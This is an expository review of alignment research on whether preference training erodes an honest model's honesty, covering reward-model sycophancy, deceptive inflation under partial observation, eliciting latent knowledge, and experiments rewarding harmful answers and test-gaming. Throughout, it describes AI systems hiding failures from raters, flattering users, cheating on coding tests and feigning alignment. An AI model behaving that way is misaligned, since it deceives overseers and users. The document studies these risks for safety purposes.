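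Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may prefer agreeable answers, as Sharma and colleagues found, even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception as the user. The second reason matters more when users rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose 20% of people believe a myth. With independent raters, the correction wins about 80% of comparisons. But nearly all users who sincerely state the myth in a prompt believe it, so the correction will usually lose if they rate the answers themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models, but they do not test this.

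They did measure how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from datasets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all the answers.

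On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, as one would expect if raters know the truth more often than not.

The measurement has some weaknesses. Instructions to support the user may also make responses warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap could reflect style. Not all the prompts contain a misconception. In one that they show, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models have between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with many that companies use.

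Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicted changes in behaviour. They had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers, so this result supports the link from reward to behaviour but does not show that rater mistakes produced the gap. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

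### Correcting the reward

To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. They look for the policy that is closest to the ordinary optimum, as measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model. In the notation used here, the penalty that achieves this is

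λ = max{0, β · ln(M₁ / M₀)}

In the Great Wall example, λ equals the reward gap, ln(7/3), at every value of β, so the false answer's share stays at 2%. When training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero and the reward is unchanged. For an already honest model, the correction only needs to prevent an increase in agreement.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They did not test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

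Applying the correction requires a detector of answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will make errors that a model in training could learn to exploit. Someone must also decide which prompts contain a false belief. Developers could do this for well-documented misconceptions, or for questions with an answer key. If the developers share the raters' mistake, they will not flag the prompt, and the reward will keep favouring the false answer. If they mistake a user's true belief for a false one, the correction will penalise the honest answer.

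### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward a false impression because they cannot see what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The rater sees only a log of the results, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it, so the rater cannot tell whether a clean log means the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure. If raters tend to assume it worked, the assistant learns to hide errors.

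Suppose the rater values a working installation at 1 and a failed one at 0, and believes that a clean log means success 80% of the time. The rater would then value a hidden failure at 0.8 and a visible failure at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would prefer the hidden failure in about 69% of comparisons, almost the same as in the Great Wall example. This rater has no false belief about how software works and may be reading the log as carefully as anyone could.

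Lang and colleagues describe a rater who sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. They show that standard RLHF then trains the model to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater rather than how good it is. The gap disappears if the rater is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the current model behaves, but they call this case unrealistic.

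An already honest model hides no failures, so a clean log means success and raters are right to trust it. But that trust would also lead them to reward the model if it started hiding failures. The raters' belief becomes false only once the model begins to exploit it, so checking their beliefs before training would find nothing wrong.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the results more than they would under the truly best policy. In overjustification, the model corrects the rater's underestimates at the expense of the task. In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Emmons illustrates both with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation,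 and carrying the broom through the living room just so the parents see it is overjustification.

When raters make mistakes because they see too little, only their overestimates threaten honesty. If they underestimate how well the model did, training rewards the model for reporting its success, at worst by cluttering the log with unnecessary detail. This overjustification wastes effort but isn't dishonest, since it gives raters a more accurate picture.

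Deceptive inflation does not require the model to understand what the rater believes. Emmons says in AXRP that the definition deliberately leaves out the model's internal reasoning, so a model that learns by trial and error that hiding messages earns approval meets it. Premise 3 can therefore hold in a weak form, in which the model responds to features that correlate with rater mistakes without recognising the mistakes.

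The definition also differs from the thought experiment's definition of dishonesty, because hiding an error message is not an assertion. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the model itself tells the rater what happened, such as an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely reports that the money is growing. Their theorem does not cover such reports, but they note that a rater who cannot see the whole situation may fail to detect a lie.

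### Interpreting ratings through the rater's beliefs

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret the ratings differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to have grasped the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. Developers who knew what the raters thought they saw could credit the approval to grasping instead.

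Lang and colleagues had already examined how much this could recover in theory. They found that when the rater's beliefs are known, feedback is sometimes enough to identify the best policy. In other cases, different sets of values would produce exactly the same feedback, and a model trained on the wrong set could perform arbitrarily badly. In small proof-of-concept experiments, accounting for the rater's limited view improved results.

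Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. This approach also covers raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it. The developers' description need not be exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and pattern of feedback that the true one allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such descriptions from the internal representations of large AI models, but their proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

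Raters' beliefs about the model's abilities also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, the shorter of which runs along a cliff. A rater who assumes that the trained car will drive perfectly will prefer the shorter route, and a car that drives less than perfectly may then go over the edge. In a study with human participants, they found that simple prompts about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. Some systematic errors may therefore be easy to reduce by giving raters better information. The study concerned preferences about an agent's behaviour, not the truth of its statements, so it does not show that the same approach would correct raters who firmly believe a myth.

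Developers could interpret each rating according to what the rater believed. If a rater believes the Great Wall myth, developers would treat approval of the false answer as approval of a true one. They could then conclude that the rater values truth and reward the model for saying the wall is not visible. But the rater might instead value answers that match their own opinions. Both motives would produce the same ratings, because the answers that seem true to the rater are the ones that match their beliefs. Knowing those beliefs would therefore not be enough to distinguish the two motives.

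## Whether the penalty would change an honest model

The fourth premise is that training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This could fail for a model that starts out honest. The model might never give the false answers that would earn the reward, or its honesty might be too well established for the reward to change.

### How rare a false answer can be

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can't reward a falsehood that the model never writes. But a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it can in principle write any answer unless its developers exclude the least likely tokens.

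The penalty's effect on an honest model depends on whether the model gives false answers often enough for the algorithm to reinforce them. Suppose raters are mistaken about 5,000 of the training questions, the honest model gives the false answer 0.1% of the time, and the algorithm samples 16 answers to each question. That makes 80,000 answers, of which about 80 are false. To produce fewer than one false answer on average, the model would have to answer falsely less than once in 80,000 attempts.

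Nearly all of the 80 false answers would each be in a group with 15 honest ones. The standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the honest answers all score the same and the false one scores higher by any amount, its score is nearly four standard deviations above the average. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare false answer when it appears. In practice, honest answers also differ in length and style, which could change their scores enough to hide a small reward for the falsehood.

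A false answer still spreads more slowly if the model rarely gives it at first. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the push away from honesty is roughly proportional to how often the false answer appears, as long as it is rare. If that push acts directly on the log-odds and nothing opposes it, a false answer takes about nine times as long to reach 50% from 0.1% as from 1%, so training might end first. The KL penalty also matters more when the false answer starts out rare. If 70% of raters prefer a false answer that starts at 0.1%, the optimal-policy formula gives it a final frequency of about 3% when β is 0.25 and 83% when β is 0.1.

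DPO can train a model on falsehoods it did not produce itself, because the dataset can include answers that other models wrote. The weight of each pair depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model. The two are identical at the start of training, so every pair has the same weight, whether the model would have given the chosen answer one time in ten or one time in a billion. However, DPO only raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is honest, DPO can do this by making the honest answer less likely without making the false one common, and the model might become vague instead.

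Experiments with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to get models to exploit an insecure checker, but none of the training runs they could feasibly study produced a high rate of exploits. Their measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were honest but buggy attempts that the checker wrongly passed. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a supplied set of exploits instead.

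Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, had more success with a behaviour that was too rare to detect at first. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to answer harmful requests whenever the user said they were one of its graders and gave low scores for hedging. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without this claim. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them when the user made the claim and to under 1% when the user did not.

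This was a single run, and zero in 313 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At a rate of 0.4%, each training step would have included about one harmful answer to reinforce. The scoring also gave partial credit, so training could have started with answers that complied only slightly. Raters who score answers on a scale could make a model less honest in the same gradual way, by first rewarding answers that leave out a caveat or sound a little too confident.

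### Habits without a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against assuming that a model trained with reward will come to want reward. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Most of these thoughts are not about reward. Similarly, pressing a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up rubbish.

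Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He thinks an agent becomes one most directly if it already makes decisions for the sake of reward, because training then reinforces this kind of thinking.

He also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that aim for it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the animals it produced do not aim for it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching the goal. Proofs that an algorithm will find the highest-scoring policy don't settle the matter either, because they rely on conditions that real agents do not meet, such as trying every action. For example, a person can go through life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

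These points count against Cotra's prediction that Alex will play the training game, but honesty can erode even if the model never thinks about its raters. Training strengthens the habits that produce honest answers when raters are right, but on questions where raters share a myth, it strengthens whatever produced the false answer. That might be a habit of repeating the most common claim about a subject or of avoiding contradiction. Turner's account of how reward works therefore supports the claim that honesty will erode on those questions, but gives a reason to doubt that the erosion will spread. A habit of repeating popular claims about space gives a model no reason to falsify a company's accounts, though a goal of pleasing its evaluators might.

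Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, and wrote that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward and raters, so it may produce thoughts about them that further training could reinforce. In the experiment where users claimed to be graders, the model's reasoning before 94% of its harmful answers gave the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. The prompt mentioned the grader, so the experiment does not show that this reasoning would arise unprompted, but training did reinforce it.

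The wider dispute over whether reward is the optimization target remains open. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

### Whether early motives persist

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the questioner, Eli, suggests that a model's early motives might survive later training. At first the model has no detailed picture of how people rate it. It learns separate lessons, such as that stabbing people is bad and that shooting them is bad, and forms simple principles from them. By the time it can predict its raters in detail, these principles may already be part of what motivates it. For honesty, the principle might be "say what you think".

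The other speaker replies that training favours a motive to get high ratings over the simpler motive wherever the two conflict. Cotra makes a similar argument about playing the training game. In Eli's Bayesian description of the limiting case, each reward either leaves the balance unchanged or adds evidence that the model should follow the rating process.

This evidence could accumulate quickly. Suppose one hypothesis is that raters prefer true answers but choose the myth by mistake 20% of the time, and the other is that 70% of raters will choose the myth. Each vote for the myth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 3.5 (0.7/0.2), and each vote against it multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3/0.8). If the second hypothesis is correct, its odds grow by a factor of about 1.8 per vote on average, so about 12 votes would overcome initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. A vote against the myth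 still favours the first hypothesis, so Eli's description is true only on average when raters are inconsistent.

But training does not have to choose between these two hypotheses, because honesty with an exception for space myths would explain the same votes.

Eli acknowledges that his hope requires the model to generalise, but not too much. A model that generalised too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still be willing to use birch-handled ones. One that generalised too much would treat every lesson as information about its raters and do whatever they would rate highly. An honest model likewise has to apply honesty to subjects its training never covered, without concluding that honesty matters only because raters usually reward it.

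Eli also compares AI systems with people, who he thinks would lie and calculate their own advantage much more if they had the mental capacity. Doing so takes effort and other people can catch them at it, so actually caring about their friends works about as well. He expects such shortcuts to be less common in AI systems with more capacity, though he thinks some problems will be too demanding for even those systems to work out in full.

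Unlike the young model that Eli describes, the already honest model is honest on every subject, which should make its honesty harder to dislodge than a few scattered lessons. But it has also finished pretraining and, by premise 3, can predict some of its raters' mistakes from the start of preference training. If honesty needs time to take hold before a model can predict its raters' mistakes, it would have to do so during the earlier training that made the model honest.

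Eli also imagines a model that, like Cotra's benevolent Alex, keeps its own values but gives raters the answers they want. Training then wouldn't push the model to change, and it could go back to acting on those values after deployment.

By the end of the dialogue, Eli finds the argument for modelling the raters plausible but remains cautious. This is partly because GPT-4 looks to him more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a system that plans towards a goal. One commenter accepts much of Turner's reasoning for training like ChatGPT's, which combines imitation with RLHF on individual actions, but not for systems that find and integrate large amounts of new information themselves. The thought experiment involves the first kind of training, so if the commenter is right, the model is less likely to develop a goal of getting high ratings.

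### Whether honesty is easier to learn

Another argument is that training might favour honesty because honesty is simpler. A deceptive model has to hold one set of beliefs and present another, and people find elaborate lies tiring to maintain. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra accepts that this could be enough for training to favour honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game. She notes that people may find lying hard because of how they evolved, but thinks something similar could plausibly happen in Alex, especially since its trainers would try to encourage honesty.

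However, Cotra expects raters' blind spots and biases to make the difference in reward significant, and doubts that a small advantage in simplicity would outweigh it. Most people are seldom in situations where lying would benefit them greatly. People who are, such as undercover agents whose lives depend on lying, often lie even though it is difficult. Her reply therefore depends on the size of the difference in reward, which she does not estimate.

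The lie in the Great Wall example also demands much less than an undercover identity. The model only has to repeat a claim that appears in its training text. It needs some way to recognise when the popular answer will score better, but it doesn't need to invent a story and keep it consistent. (Whether it is simpler overall to predict what people believe or to report one's own knowledge is a separate question.)

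Cotra also discusses an argument close to Eli's. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults easily catch them, and most grow up to avoid theft even when they could get away with it. A model might likewise learn to dislike clever tricks while it is still bad at them. Cotra replies that it could just as easily learn some other attitude that was rewarded early, such as curiosity, and she is sceptical that an aversion to tricks would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also doubts that a pretrained model resembles an impressionable child, since its training data may include many papers about reinforcement learning. The thought experiment assumes that the model did learn honesty, so her first reply doesn't apply, but the other two do.

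Developers could try to make honesty easier for the model to learn. In one scheme Cotra considers, the model answers questions from people who think the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round judge its honesty. In a longer version, sixth-graders judge its honesty toward third-graders, ninth-graders judge its honesty toward sixth-graders, and so on. After many such rounds, the model might learn that always being honest is safest. Cotra expects a capable model to infer that the sequence must end somewhere, and to act as if the best-informed evaluators its developers could employ were always judging it. It would stop repeating the flat-Earthers' mistakes but could still exploit any mistakes that those evaluators shared.

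She also warns that more varied training could make the problem worse. With a narrow set of tasks, developers might be able to ensure, with difficulty, that a simple rule of honesty always earns the most reward. But when a model keeps facing unfamiliar and tricky situations, working out how to maximise reward in each one is likely to earn more than following a fixed rule.

Some machine learning researchers distrust theoretical predictions about what training will produce because gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network, has often worked better than theory suggested. For example, very large networks often do better on new examples than somewhat smaller ones, although one might expect networks with too many parameters for their data to memorise the data and do badly on new examples. Cotra thinks such cases show that gradient descent is surprisingly good at finding models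 that score highly. This doesn't reassure her, because she worries about what happens when the highest-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour people want.

She says she would change her mind if researchers made many correct predictions, in different areas, that training would fail to produce the behaviour it rewarded. For example, they might reward a model that can recognise red for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. An honest model that reliably stayed honest despite a reward for dishonesty would be another such result.

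### Training models against their character

In their main experiments, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model did not have the cheese and America preferences, so the researchers could use them to track how much of the new character survived. The honesty rule forbade the model from asserting what it believed to be false and from misleading people by implication or omission.

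The character training began with about 25 million tokens of synthetic documents describing the model's character, continued with example answers consistent with the constitution, and ended with reinforcement learning in which another AI model judged its answers. The researchers trained three versions that gave different justifications for the rules, but this made little difference to the later results.

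They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests stated plainly. In some runs, a judge that applied the constitution scored the rest of the training prompts. The table gives the share of new requests, also disguised as mathematics problems, that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Model and training | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
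|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| With character training | at most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| With character training, constitution still rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training therefore slowed the change without preventing it. In a control run, the researchers replaced the harmful mathematics problems with harmless prompts, and harmful answers rose only to about the original model's starting level. So most of the increase came from the reward for harmful answers rather than from further training in general.

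A second control makes it unclear why character training slowed the change. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm reached 59% after 60 steps, within the range for models that had the rule. Its rate before this training was also low, under 1%. The character-trained models may all have changed more slowly because they began with fewer harmful answers to reinforce, as the sampling objection would predict. If so, honesty training might delay honesty erosion simply by making false answers rare.

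The trained models retained their rules. By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that argued the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Showing the models the constitution again reduced harmful answers somewhat, but most of the effect of the training remained. A model under pressure to be dishonest might similarly keep its honesty rule but reason that leaving out an unwelcome fact does not mislead anyone.

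The second kind of training rewarded models on coding tasks where they could pass the tests without properly solving the problem. On one set of impossible programming tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting roughly a quarter of the training material to questions about the constitution did not reduce cheating on such tasks.

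The models kept some of their character outside the behaviour that training rewarded. After the coding training, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on a set of short written tasks. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training. The preference for America often eroded, but it also did so when the later training did not reward breaking any of the rules.

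The results for honesty were similarly mixed. Khursheed and colleagues used the MASK questions in which someone pressures the model to state a falsehood. After training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often, while the character-trained models' rate barely rose. One of the character-trained models lied more after the coding training, but it also lied more after ordinary training on bug fixes, where it could not pass by editing the tests. Some of the increase in lying may therefore come from further training of any kind, even if that training doesn't reward dishonesty.

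The rewarded behaviour also spread beyond the training prompts. The original model became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests framed as programming tasks, but hardly more willing to answer those written as plain requests or scenes from a story. After the same training, all the models were more likely to take harmful actions in simulated office scenarios, such as sending confidential documents to an outsider. They showed almost no extreme views or behaviour on a separate test for these.

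Khursheed and colleagues cite other studies in which good character lasted longer. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly after later capabilities training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character lasted there because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. In another study they cite, Baines and colleagues found that a small fraction of conflicting data could erase the effects of similar training.

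None of the character-trained models was close to completely honest at the start. Their rate of lying on MASK fell after the first two stages of character training but rose almost to its original level after the third. Two of the three versions also took harmful actions in the office scenarios more often than the original model (9.6% and 6.5% of cases, compared with 2.4%). Another evaluation, *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026), also found that most character-trained models acquire the intended values, but with side effects.

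The training also differed from ordinary preference training because the researchers deliberately rewarded harmful answers. Mathematics problems made up half of the training prompts, so the reward came up far more often than a reward for repeating a particular myth would. They also trained only one 20-billion-parameter model, through a small set of added weights. The results show that a strong, frequent reward can overcome trained character, but not how strong or frequent a reward for false answers would need to be.

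*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) uses a reward closer to the one in the thought experiment: in medical conversations, part of the score rewards sycophantic answers. However, the experiment starts with Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, so it does not test whether prior honesty training would have protected the model.

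## Reporting what a human would believe

A model that earns reward for repeating its raters' mistakes could change in at least two ways. It could stay honest in general but learn exceptions, such as popular myths about space. Or it could answer every question by predicting what a human judge would believe. It would then be wrong wherever the judge was wrong, even on subjects that never came up in training.

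The standard account of this second possibility comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report facts that it has worked out but people cannot check.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. A model called the predictor uses the first part of the security camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions for the machinery to predict the rest of the video. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system chooses actions that lead to such videos. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the predicted video would still look fine.

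To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have computed that the picture would be false. ARC proposes to get at this information by adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about situations that people cannot follow.

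This training could produce a direct translator, which puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether people would call that point "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Training could also produce a human simulator, which takes from the predictor only what a person would see (the video and the actions) and works out what that person would conclude. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

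| What happens | What the judge believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "Yes", marked right | "Yes", marked right |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | "No", marked right | "No", marked right |
| A robber tampers with the camera and takes it | It is there | "No", marked wrong | "Yes", marked right |
| Nobody touches it, but a camera fault makes the room look empty | It is gone | "Yes", marked wrong | "No", marked right |

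The simulator never loses a mark, because it predicts exactly what the judge believes and the marks depend on that belief. The already honest model is a direct translator, so a rater who believes the Great Wall myth marks it down for answering truthfully, just as the deceived judge does in the third row.

### Why perfect labels give only a tie

If developers could remove every case in which the judge is wrong, only the first two rows of the table would remain. In those rows, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same marks. Christiano and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the marks alone which reporter training would produce.

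A tie is a more serious problem for ARC than for the thought experiment. ARC's reporter starts untrained, so training could produce either a translator or a simulator. An already honest model starts as a translator, and if it earns full marks, the reward does not push it to change. But if some other part of training turned it into a simulator, neither the reward nor the KL penalty would correct it, since a simulator would earn the same marks and answer the training prompts just as the reference model does.

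If training favoured the translator for some reason other than the labels, it could still produce the translator despite a few wrong labels. Suppose a learner looks for the shortest total description of its data, counting the reporter and a correction for each label the reporter fails to predict. If the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator and each wrong label adds 10 bits of corrections to the translator's total, then 100 wrong labels cancel its advantage. In a set of a million labels, that is an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

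Christiano and colleagues consider a much stricter case, in which developers need a billion labels with no errors. They think developers might achieve this with a realistic level of care, though checking every label that carefully could cost too much. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a judge might be mistaken, and dropping a label if the judge then becomes unsure. Developers could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour and recheck them. Shapira and colleagues' tests of public reward models suggest that ordinary preference training falls far short of this standard.

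### Penalising only clear mistakes

Christiano had described the same two outcomes earlier in 2021, in posts on the Alignment Forum. He called honest answering the intended policy. Under the instrumental policy, a model answers well only because good answers score well, so its answers would get worse wherever people could not tell good from bad. He wrote that training might favour the instrumental policy because the training data may contain predictable errors, and because a model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability.

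Part of his remedy was to change what counts as an error. If developers train a model to reproduce human answers word for word, even a true answer loses marks for being worded differently, and predicting the wording takes a detailed model of the person. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose comparing each answer A with an alternative A′:

loss = 1 if A is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

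An honest answer is then not penalised for unusual wording, or when the judge is unsure. The rule would ignore most slight preferences, such as one for a false answer that merely sounds more confident. But judges who are sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would call the honest answer unambiguously worse, so the rule would penalise it as before.

Christiano also pointed out that a wrong label matters only if the model can identify the mistake. If a person counting the chairs in a room misses one that is hidden from view, the label is wrong, but it favours the instrumental policy only if the model has inferred that the chair is there. Developers therefore need to avoid only the mistakes that the model can identify, though this becomes harder as the model's knowledge grows.

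### Better-informed judges

Another approach is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the video. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who runs the vault's machinery and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong.

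But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Developers could then have AI assistants teach the operator more physics, which would expose this reporter too. Another reporter could simulate the best-informed person those assistants could produce. It would fail only on knowledge that the predictor has and that people lack even with this help.

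Such knowledge may exist because training a network to predict can take fewer resources than learning the same things through science. ARC's example is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. The same obstacle applies to Cotra's sequence of increasingly knowledgeable evaluators.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use simulation rather than prevent it. During training, it varies the quality of the oversight and tells the language model how good it is. In deployment, it asks the model for answers that would satisfy an "ideal" evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator from training. A model could instead take "ideal" to mean a very careful human, who would still miss the attack based on unfamiliar physics.

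### Which is easier to learn

If the two reporters perform equally well on the training data, the result depends on which is easier to learn. At first sight, that should be the translator. A simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions, while a translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's calculations.

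Christiano and colleagues reply that a simulator's complexity depends only on how complicated human thinking is, while a translator's complexity grows as the predictor's model of the world moves further from ours. They make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by simple rules. In their example, people in such a world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they recognise objects by how these counts change. A simulator needs a description of how the objects behave, while a translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The description of these patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the description of the objects' behaviour grows more slowly, so the translator is more complicated if the objects are large enough.

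Penalising slow reporters might favour the honest translator more reliably than penalising complex ones. A translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened, whereas a simulator has to reason through the video again from a human point of view. The penalty would fail if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is quick, but ARC could not rule out a set of questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

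These arguments assume that a simulator has to build its own model of people. But a language model trained on human text can already predict what people would say, so a simulator could reuse that ability with little added complexity. Christiano illustrated this with a simplicity prior, under which each extra bit of description halves a model's starting probability. In his example, the model's picture of the world takes N bits, with N around a trillion. Translating it honestly into language takes 10,000 more bits, while finding its prediction of a human answer takes only 1,000 more. The simulator's description is therefore 9,000 bits shorter, so the simulator starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable.

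Christiano's proposal was to make the honest translation pay for itself. The translation contains information about language, and so does the model's picture of people, so a learner should not have to pay for that information twice. In his scheme the learner first specifies half of its picture of the world and both ways of answering, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half, which includes the people, under the condition that the two ways of answering agree on the training questions. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible ways to fill it in meets this condition, imposing it saves 10,000 bits. The total is

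(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is as much as the simulator requires, so even if the scheme works, it produces another tie. Christiano hoped to break the tie with a second, more careful set of labels that would expose mistakes in the first.

Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, worked through this proposal with Christiano. He first asked whether the problem was real. He thought it very plausible that a model that contains people would already supply the language needed for an honest translation, but he found two exceptions. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, it may be hard to read off what their words mean. If it represents them as reasoning in language with human biases, the simplest translation would copy those biases.

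Hubinger then looked for simpler models that would exploit the agreement condition. If the learner checks the condition only on the training data, a model can use the check to learn facts about those data instead of about language. The condition then reduces the model's complexity too little to offset what the honest translation adds. Checking all possible questions avoids this, but then the condition must apply only to questions that people could understand. A model can meet it by representing people who understand nothing, which Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem. He thought this seemed basically fatal to the revised version, though he suggested ways to look for a fix.

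ARC rejects any training strategy for which someone can describe one plausible failure. Its counterexamples therefore show that simplicity and speed do not guarantee a translator, but they do not show that simulators are likely. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy works even in the worst case.

Starting with an honest model also changes the comparison, because the model can already translate what it knows into answers and, as a language model, can also predict human answers. Preference training would only need to change when the model uses each ability. A rule for when to use human prediction could be short ("whenever a rater will score the answer") or long (a list of separate myths). The difficulty of building a translator or a simulator from nothing is weak evidence about which rule a model would learn.

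### What training on behaviour can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues turned ARC's informal argument into theorems. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and give the agent its own, possibly mistaken, version of it. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

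where P_A is probability according to the agent's own version. An honest agent gives its best guess. On this definition, an agent that thinks sunshine 60% likely, and rain and fog 20% each, is honest if it says "The sun is shining". A model that dropped its caveats to please raters would therefore still count as honest, as long as its best guess stayed the same.

An honest answer can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee trusts linesmen who are correct 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes.

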